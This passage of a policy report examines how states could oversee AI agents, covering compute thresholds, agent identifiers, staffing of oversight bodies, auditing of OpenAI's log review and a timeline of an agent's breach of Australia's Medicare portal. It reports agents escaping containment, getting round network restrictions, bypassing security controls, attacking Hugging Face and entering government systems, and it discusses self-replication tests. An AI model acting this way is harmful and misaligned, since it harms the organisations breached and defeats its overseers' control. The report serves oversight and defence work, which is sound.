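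$$\frac{8 \times 10^{15} \times 0.1}{2 \times 10^{11}} = 4{,}000 \text{ tokens a second}$$

That is enough for 80 agents each writing 50 tokens a second. About 1,200 agents, the number that used OpenAI's message board in the summer, would need only 15 such servers, or 120 chips. A larger model would need more, but even ten times as many chips would be hard to find from outside.

On the same assumptions, the 750 chips in the new American export rule could run about 7,500 agents. But the rule counts access to chips for any use, whereas the EU and California thresholds count only training.

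Aguirre's speed limit for running models, $10^{20}$ operations a second, equals the combined full speed of 100,000 of these chips. Any closely linked group of about 1,000 chips would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. These rules would restrain very large swarms, but neither would cover a group of 120 chips.

Software can currently tell whether chips are training a model or running one by how they use power and the network. That may get harder because developers increasingly train agents by having them attempt tasks repeatedly, which means that much of the training consists of running the model. Ansari found no comprehensive proposal for governing the compute used to run models.

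Finding the chips would not reveal what the agents were doing with them. The attack on Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own systems, so a perfect chip register would have shown nothing unusual. A state can use chip checks to work out where to look, but it still needs logs, chains of thought and people who can interpret them to learn how the agents behave. CeSIA's *Key issues*, part of an AI safety textbook, similarly argues that inspectors verifying a treaty ban on AI that launches cyberattacks might need a country's source code, training data and test environments.

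### Open-weight models and agents without an operator

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the delay that control over training provides depends partly on how far such models lag behind the leading ones. In 2024 Epoch AI put the lag at about a year. In October 2025 it estimated an average of about three months on a broad measure of ability. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is usually at most 6 to 12 months, which also matters because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

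These figures suggest that a newly dangerous ability could become freely available three months to a year after it first appears. The real lag may be longer, since a model can match a leading model on published tests and still do worse on unfamiliar work. But a state that wants to use that time to repair its websites should probably plan for three months.

An agent might also copy itself. It would need a model's parameters, which an open-weight model would supply, and suitable computers that it could keep under its control. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on separate steps of this process under simplified conditions. The results it had published by the end of 2025 showed rapid improvement on those steps, but did not show that a model could complete the whole process and survive against real defences.

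Some agents could lack an identifiable operator for more ordinary reasons. Someone might start one under a false name, or leave one running and forget about it. If the agent used rented chips in a data centre, a register would lead officials to the building's owner, who could identify the account and shut it down. If it ran on a home computer or hijacked machines, the register would probably not help, because most proposals exempt consumer hardware. Customer identity checks by cloud companies may therefore be the most useful barrier, though they would not catch everyone.

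### Identifiers for agents

Chip records do not show who is responsible for an agent, so some researchers want agents to carry identification. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. The legal architecture AULA develops a similar idea with a registry of agents.

In one possible registration system, the operator proves its identity to a registry, which issues a credential for each agent. When the agent visits a website or places an order, it presents its credential, and the receiving computer validates and records it. If the agent misbehaves, the victim reports its identifier to the registry, which contacts the operator and can cancel the credential so that other websites turn the agent away.

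A bank could reject payments from unregistered agents, and a cloud company could decline to rent them chips. Public websites would have more trouble, because an unregistered agent can pass for a person. A site could demand identification from every visitor, but excluding some agents this way would require people to give up their privacy. Someone could also steal a valid credential.

Operators can partly prevent agents from leaving out their identifiers by having the operators' own network equipment attach the identifiers to all outgoing traffic. This would not have been a complete solution for OpenAI, because its agents found routes around their network restrictions. But it would have let Hugging Face identify any traffic that passed through the equipment as OpenAI's, without searching for a server name.

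### Signs that control is holding or failing

By the earlier arithmetic, a hidden run of $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips, or about 0.16% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's count. To rule out such a run even if every missing chip were in one building, a chip register would have to account for all but about 32,000 of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that something like a million are unaccounted for in public data. Intelligence agencies may know where many of them are, and the rest are probably scattered, but the public evidence falls far short of that standard.

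With threefold annual gains, the number of missing chips would also have to fall to about 3,600 within two years for the register to give the same assurance. A government laboratory could measure the actual rate of gains by retraining a model every year to match the abilities of a frontier model from two years before, and publishing how much compute this took. If the retraining kept needing more than about 10,000 chips for 90 days, states could still find most undeclared sites from outside. If it needed fewer than 1,000, a threshold would mainly constrain developers that chose to obey it.

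Governments should also watch whether chip production stays concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari reports disagreement about how far behind it is. If Chinese factories began making frontier chips in large numbers, control of ASML and TSMC would no longer be enough, and a shared register would work only if China joined it.

States need a separate way to measure their control over running agents. Officials could randomly sample incidents in which an agent entered a system without permission. They could record how often investigators identified the operator within a day, and whether a chip record or an agent identifier led them to the operator. If the share of operators identified within a day rose, registration would be helping in a way that chip controls do not. If investigators could trace most incidents only to a hijacked computer or a false name,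 states would have to rely mainly on protecting the systems that agents attack.

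## What oversight capacity would take, and what states have

An official who traced an agent to its operator would still need someone to call, a right to the logs and a way to check that the agent had stopped. Whatever form oversight takes, a government needs some ability to do six things:

- know which capable systems exist and where they run;
- examine them;
- receive and investigate reports of incidents;
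- order a stop and confirm that it worked;
- protect its own computer systems;
- coordinate with other governments.

The table gives estimates of what each would take in a country that hosts about five frontier developers. The staff numbers are rough. They are based on a team of 15 examiners for each developer, which is at the low end of what the Federal Reserve has used for the largest banks, and an incident desk with three seats staffed around the clock. Covering one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time people, allowing for holidays and sick leave.

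| Function | Staff | Access and equipment | Legal power | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know what exists | 15 analysts and data-centre engineers | Developers' lists of internal models; chip, cloud and power records | Compulsory registration; site visits | An entry for each new model before regular use |
| Examine | 75 engineers and risk specialists | Parameters, raw chains of thought, training records and staff; computers at the developer's offices | Entry; penalties for withholding or deleting records | Weeks for a new model, days after an incident |
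| Investigate incidents | 15 on the desk, 15 investigators | Complete logs, secure storage and software to search them | Reporting deadlines; orders to preserve evidence | Same-day warning to the victim; first findings in a week |
| Stop and confirm | 10 lawyers and engineers on call | A list of running copies; server records from both developer and victim | Emergency orders with quick court review | An order within an hour, confirmation within a day |
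| Protect state systems | 60 in a central team, plus each agency's own staff | Government networks, decoys and automatic monitoring | Authority to make agencies repair a system or take it offline | Minutes to block an intruder, hours to close a site |
| Coordinate abroad | 10 liaison officers | A secure line to each partner | Permission to share confidential reports | Same day |

That makes 200 people. If each costs $250,000 a year, including office space and support, the total is $50 million a year before any spending on computing. A country without a frontier developer could leave most of the registering, examining and stopping to other countries and would need only about 100 people.

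Investigators need the original logs because they may not be able to reproduce an incident. Participants at a NIST workshop in May said that an AI system may behave differently when rerun under similar conditions, and that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may each hold part of the record, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. ExecutiveGov also reports that Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September to create a five-member federal board to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, so it could not order anyone to stop what they were doing.

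### The agencies that exist

The main American body for testing frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST and was until recently called CAISI. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

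Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, apparently without counting the loan. Both comparisons imply that the institute has $80 million to $90 million a year, close to the £66 million it has cited when recruiting.

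| Body | Money and staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None; tests models by agreement |
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million a year, plus a loan; under a third of the UK institute's staff | None; tests models by agreement |
| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Not public; the NSA keeps its budget and staff numbers secret | None; advises companies and agencies |
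| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work on AI | Can demand documents, test models, seek fines and restrict or recall models |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million from the government to set it up | None; advises ministers and regulators |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Draws on the staff of its member institutes | None; Chinese ministries hold the powers |

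No body in the table combines strong legal powers with a large team devoted to testing frontier models. The EU AI Office has the powers, but its staff also write guidance, promote AI in industry and help national authorities. In 2025 it sought contractors for about €9 million of work on testing the riskiest models. The Chinese association, formed in 2025, is a network of universities and research bodies that represents China in talks with foreign institutes.

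CAISSI is also unstable. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press cites people who think the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. But CAISSI's findings seem to have had little effect on the June order against Anthropic's models, and that same month the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

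The British institute has no more formal authority than CAISSI, but ministers seem to listen to it more. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from the American centre. The companies chose what to list, so the American centre may have unpublished findings, which would make its work hard for the public to judge.

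### The size of OpenAI's log review

Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, draws on a company update of 30 September to describe OpenAI's search of its old records for further breaches. OpenAI is working back month by month through about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of logs, using about 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. After a broad search, AI models narrow down the results in three rounds, and human investigators then look at each remaining case.

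By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without permission or affected the availability of its services. The cases include agents that used exposed passwords and agents that posted spam on other people's websites. A notice does not necessarily mean that an agent broke in or saw private information. After a month of searching, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

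CAISSI's annual appropriation would pay for about 20 days of this work. Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 AI chips, fewer than OpenAI is using to read its old logs. Copying 50 petabytes of records over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 15 months, so officials would have to search the records where OpenAI keeps them.

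### Checking the review without repeating it

A regulator needs to find out whether the archive is complete, whether OpenAI's search catches the breaches in it, and whether OpenAI judges those breaches correctly. It does not need to search everything again to do this.

Officials could test whether the archive is complete by checking it against records that OpenAI keeps for other reasons. They could pick 1,000 jobs at random from the servers' list of job identifiers, or from the accounts for computing time, and look for each one in the archive. OpenAI would have to explain any missing job, though its absence would not prove that anyone had hidden it.

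Random sampling is much worse for testing the search itself, because breaches are rare. Suppose there were a billion runs and OpenAI's search had missed 1,000 breaches. If officials read 10,000 runs chosen at random, they would have only a 1% chance of finding one of them.

They would do better to plant realistic breaches in the records and count how many the search finds. They could also run a separate search of their own, with a model from another developer, on runs in which agents had internet access. If OpenAI's search finds $n_1$ breaches there, the regulator's finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the total is roughly

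$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

A regulator could estimate the total number of breaches with the capture-recapture formula, which ecologists use to estimate fish populations. If OpenAI found 60 breaches and the regulator found 40, with 30 in common, there would be about 80 in all (60 × 40 ÷ 30). The two searches together would have found 70 of these, and OpenAI's search alone would have found 60, or 75%. The formula assumes that the searches make unrelated mistakes, but AI models often make the same ones, so the true total would probably be higher.

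Officials could use victims' records to check OpenAI's review without relying on the company's archive. They could ask 20 organisations to search their own logs for visits from OpenAI's network addresses, then see whether the review had found the suspicious ones.

Judging the cases requires staff more than computing power. If officials spent two hours on each of 400 cases that OpenAI's investigators had dismissed, five people could finish in four weeks. The second search would cost more. If the full review lasted 180 days, it would cost at least $90 million in computing, and searching a tenth of the records again would cost about $9 million. That $9 million is nearly all of CAISSI's appropriation, so a law would probably have to make the developer pay for the second search.

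Officials would also need a legal right to do any of this. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked OpenAI for logs on 10 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August without them, and he called the response "insufficient". One congressman's letter cannot compel a company to hand over its logs. A regulator would need the power to run its own search on OpenAI's machines, choose its own samples and penalise the company for deleting records.

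### Ways to build public expertise

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. CAISI can hire directly for the post of *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* because NIST has "a severe shortage of candidates", according to the job advertisement. NIST has its own performance-based pay system, but a ceiling still keeps most federal specialists' pay just under $200,000 a year. In 2025 Anthropic commonly advertised research engineering jobs at $300,000 or more before shares. The British institute offered up to £145,000 that year, more than half of it an allowance on top of normal civil service pay.

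The British approach has worked fairly well, since the institute has built a large technical team without matching private salaries. CAISSI has also attracted good people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models. But shares in a successful developer can be worth more than any salary a government could justify, and higher pay does not protect experts from being dismissed for political reasons. A House bill would raise CAISSI's budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said at a hearing covered by FedScoop that CAISSI needs closer to $100 million.

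Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants skilled people to come to government for "tours of duty". Employees on loan from a developer or a university would know current methods and would not have to give up a private career. The CAISI post, which can last up to four years, fits this idea. However, such loans increase the risk of capture, and examiners who return to a developer take knowledge of the regulator's methods with them. Ties to a past employer can also put an official's job at risk. Transformer reports that people attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A regulator could reduce the risk of capture by barring people on loan from overseeing their former and likely future employers, but there are so few frontier developers that this would often exclude the people who know a company best.

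Governments could also buy more computing power. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) describes a US programme that funds scientific uses of AI. Darío Gil, who leads it, warns of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura of the National Science Foundation expects the agency to be "priced out of" the most powerful systems, but thinks researchers can do useful work with systems one level below those.

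The next level down may be enough for a regulator. Examiners can test an unreleased model on its developer's machines. They need their own machines mainly to test open-weight models, analyse logs from an investigation and run tests that developers must not see in advance. NIST already has a small programme for this last kind of test. It launched in July and, according to ExecutiveGov, tests models on data that developers cannot access. Publicly owned computers become outdated quickly, and owning them does not give officials a right to access a developer's model.

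AI tools could let a small staff monitor much more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) cites a study of the US government between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. As railways and the telegraph reached more of the country, politicians could monitor distant officials more closely, and the federal bureaucracy grew. AI might similarly make AI agents easier to monitor. But *AI and Leviathan* also predicts that private companies will adopt AI much faster than governments, in which case regulators could fall further behind even as their tools improve.

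These tools also make mistakes that officials may not notice. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One AI-generated entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classes the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure. That label is questionable for Hugging Face's website, and an official who sorted incidents by such labels might send investigators to the wrong ones. Regulators that use AI need people to check samples of its work. They also need models from more than one company, because the best tools come from the companies they oversee.

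Small countries could pool their experts. Ten governments that each spent $5 million could hire about 20 people apiece, too few to both examine a developer and staff an incident desk overnight. Together they could hire the full 200. An international network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024 with members including Australia, Britain, the EU and the United States, has run joint tests of AI agents. But the network has no power over developers, and a developer's home government can still cut its partners off, as the United States did when it restricted Mythos and Fable. States may also hesitate to share the weaknesses they find in models, because their own intelligence services could use them.

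Australian security agencies want the government to let OpenAI and Anthropic train models in Australia, which they think would give the government "access and influence", according to Information Age. Australian inspectors could then visit at least some of the machines. But Australia would also gain an industry it would be reluctant to lose, and copies of the same models would still run elsewhere.

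### What each view needs

| Function | Licensing | Supervised audits | Existing law | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know what exists | Every model above the threshold, including internal ones | Every developer that must have an auditor | Who ran an agent that caused harm | Every large training run and almost all AI chips |
| Examine | Officials examine models | Auditors examine models; officials check the auditors | Experts examine evidence for a case | Inspectors with the fullest access |
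| Investigate incidents | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Stop and confirm | Suspension of a licence | Order from the supervising regulator | Court order | Halt to a training run |
| Protect state systems | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Coordinate abroad | Useful for foreign developers | Useful for accepting each other's auditors | Needed for evidence held abroad | Indispensable |

The views differ most over examination. Under licensing, the state needs the full 75 examiners. If auditors do that work, the state might need about 20 examiners to repeat samples of it, but they must be at least as skilled as the auditors. Courts can hire experts case by case, although an expert who has never seen inside a frontier developer will have trouble interpreting its logs. A treaty would also require inspectors for data centres in other countries, who are not among the 200.

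Under all four views, a government needs investigators, a way to confirm that an agent has stopped, and well-defended systems of its own. The defences matter most under the view that relies on existing law, because courts act only after harm. A government that has not chosen between the views can start with the incident desk, the investigators and the central security team, which account for 90 of the 200 staff. NIST and the non-profit MITRE are running a two-year project on AI agents that detect and repair attacks on power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure.

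### The Medicare breach with these functions in place

The benefit to Australia would have depended mostly on how soon OpenAI noticed the breach. OpenAI's new monitoring has several layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Software looks for warning patterns inside a model, other models review its reasoning and actions, and AI investigators can read its whole record before a person takes over. In September, the system flagged within 15 minutes an agent that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI ran the system on the Hugging Face records, it raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke in.

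OpenAI ran the replay itself and knew what the system was supposed to catch. The Medicare agent might also have been harder to spot, because its research task gave it a plausible reason to visit a statistics website, whereas the September agent was not supposed to be online at all. So the table includes a slower case, in which live monitoring misses the breach and a weekly search of the logs finds it. Both cases assume that OpenAI must report within 24 hours, that a national desk passes on the warning at once, and that the agency takes a day to confirm the fault, about as long as it took in September.

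| Step | What happened | Live monitoring finds it | Weekly search finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 19 June | 19 June |
| OpenAI has a record | By 12 August | 19 June | By 26 June |
| Australia receives the warning | 10 September | By 20 June | By 27 June |
| Prime Minister's office and AI Safety Institute know | 19 September | By 20 June | By 27 June |
| Portal goes offline | 15 September | By 21 June | By 28 June |
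| Days from breach to closure | 88 | 2 | 9 |

The desk would have sent the warning to ministers and the AI Safety Institute at the same time as to the agency, because its rules would cover an agent's uninstructed entry into any government system, however little data it took. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's email described a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. A trained officer would probably have recognised at once that this was serious.

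Officials at a single desk might also have noticed a pattern. OpenAI's agents had accessed sites belonging to at least three other Australian bodies, including the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. Zahn reports that OpenAI notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. Officials who saw these reports together could have warned every department that publishes statistics.

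The desk would then have asked OpenAI to end the run, cancel any credentials the agent had used and search for other agents that had visited the portal. The portal's logs would have shown whether the visits had stopped. In September, the Signals Directorate had to schedule a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco five days in advance. A liaison officer with a standing contact could have spoken to that team the same day.

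Only a better-defended portal or tighter limits on the agent would have prevented the breach, because the agent could have read the files before even a 15-minute alert. Still, in the faster case, the government would have fixed the vulnerability before most other intruders had time to find it.

Australia could not have required most of this by itself, because OpenAI ran the agent in California. OpenAI now supports some of the necessary rules and has asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it also offers to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose and respond to such incidents. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that it is better to warn people "even with partial information". Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would notify the authorities within days.

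If Australia had only had an incident desk of its own, it would still have waited until 10 September for OpenAI's email. An officer could have read the email that night and the agency could have closed the portal by 11 September, saving four of the 88 days. Services Australia already had a round-the-clock security operations centre. If that centre had spotted the agent in the portal's logs on 19 June, Australia could have saved nearly all 88 days without OpenAI's help.
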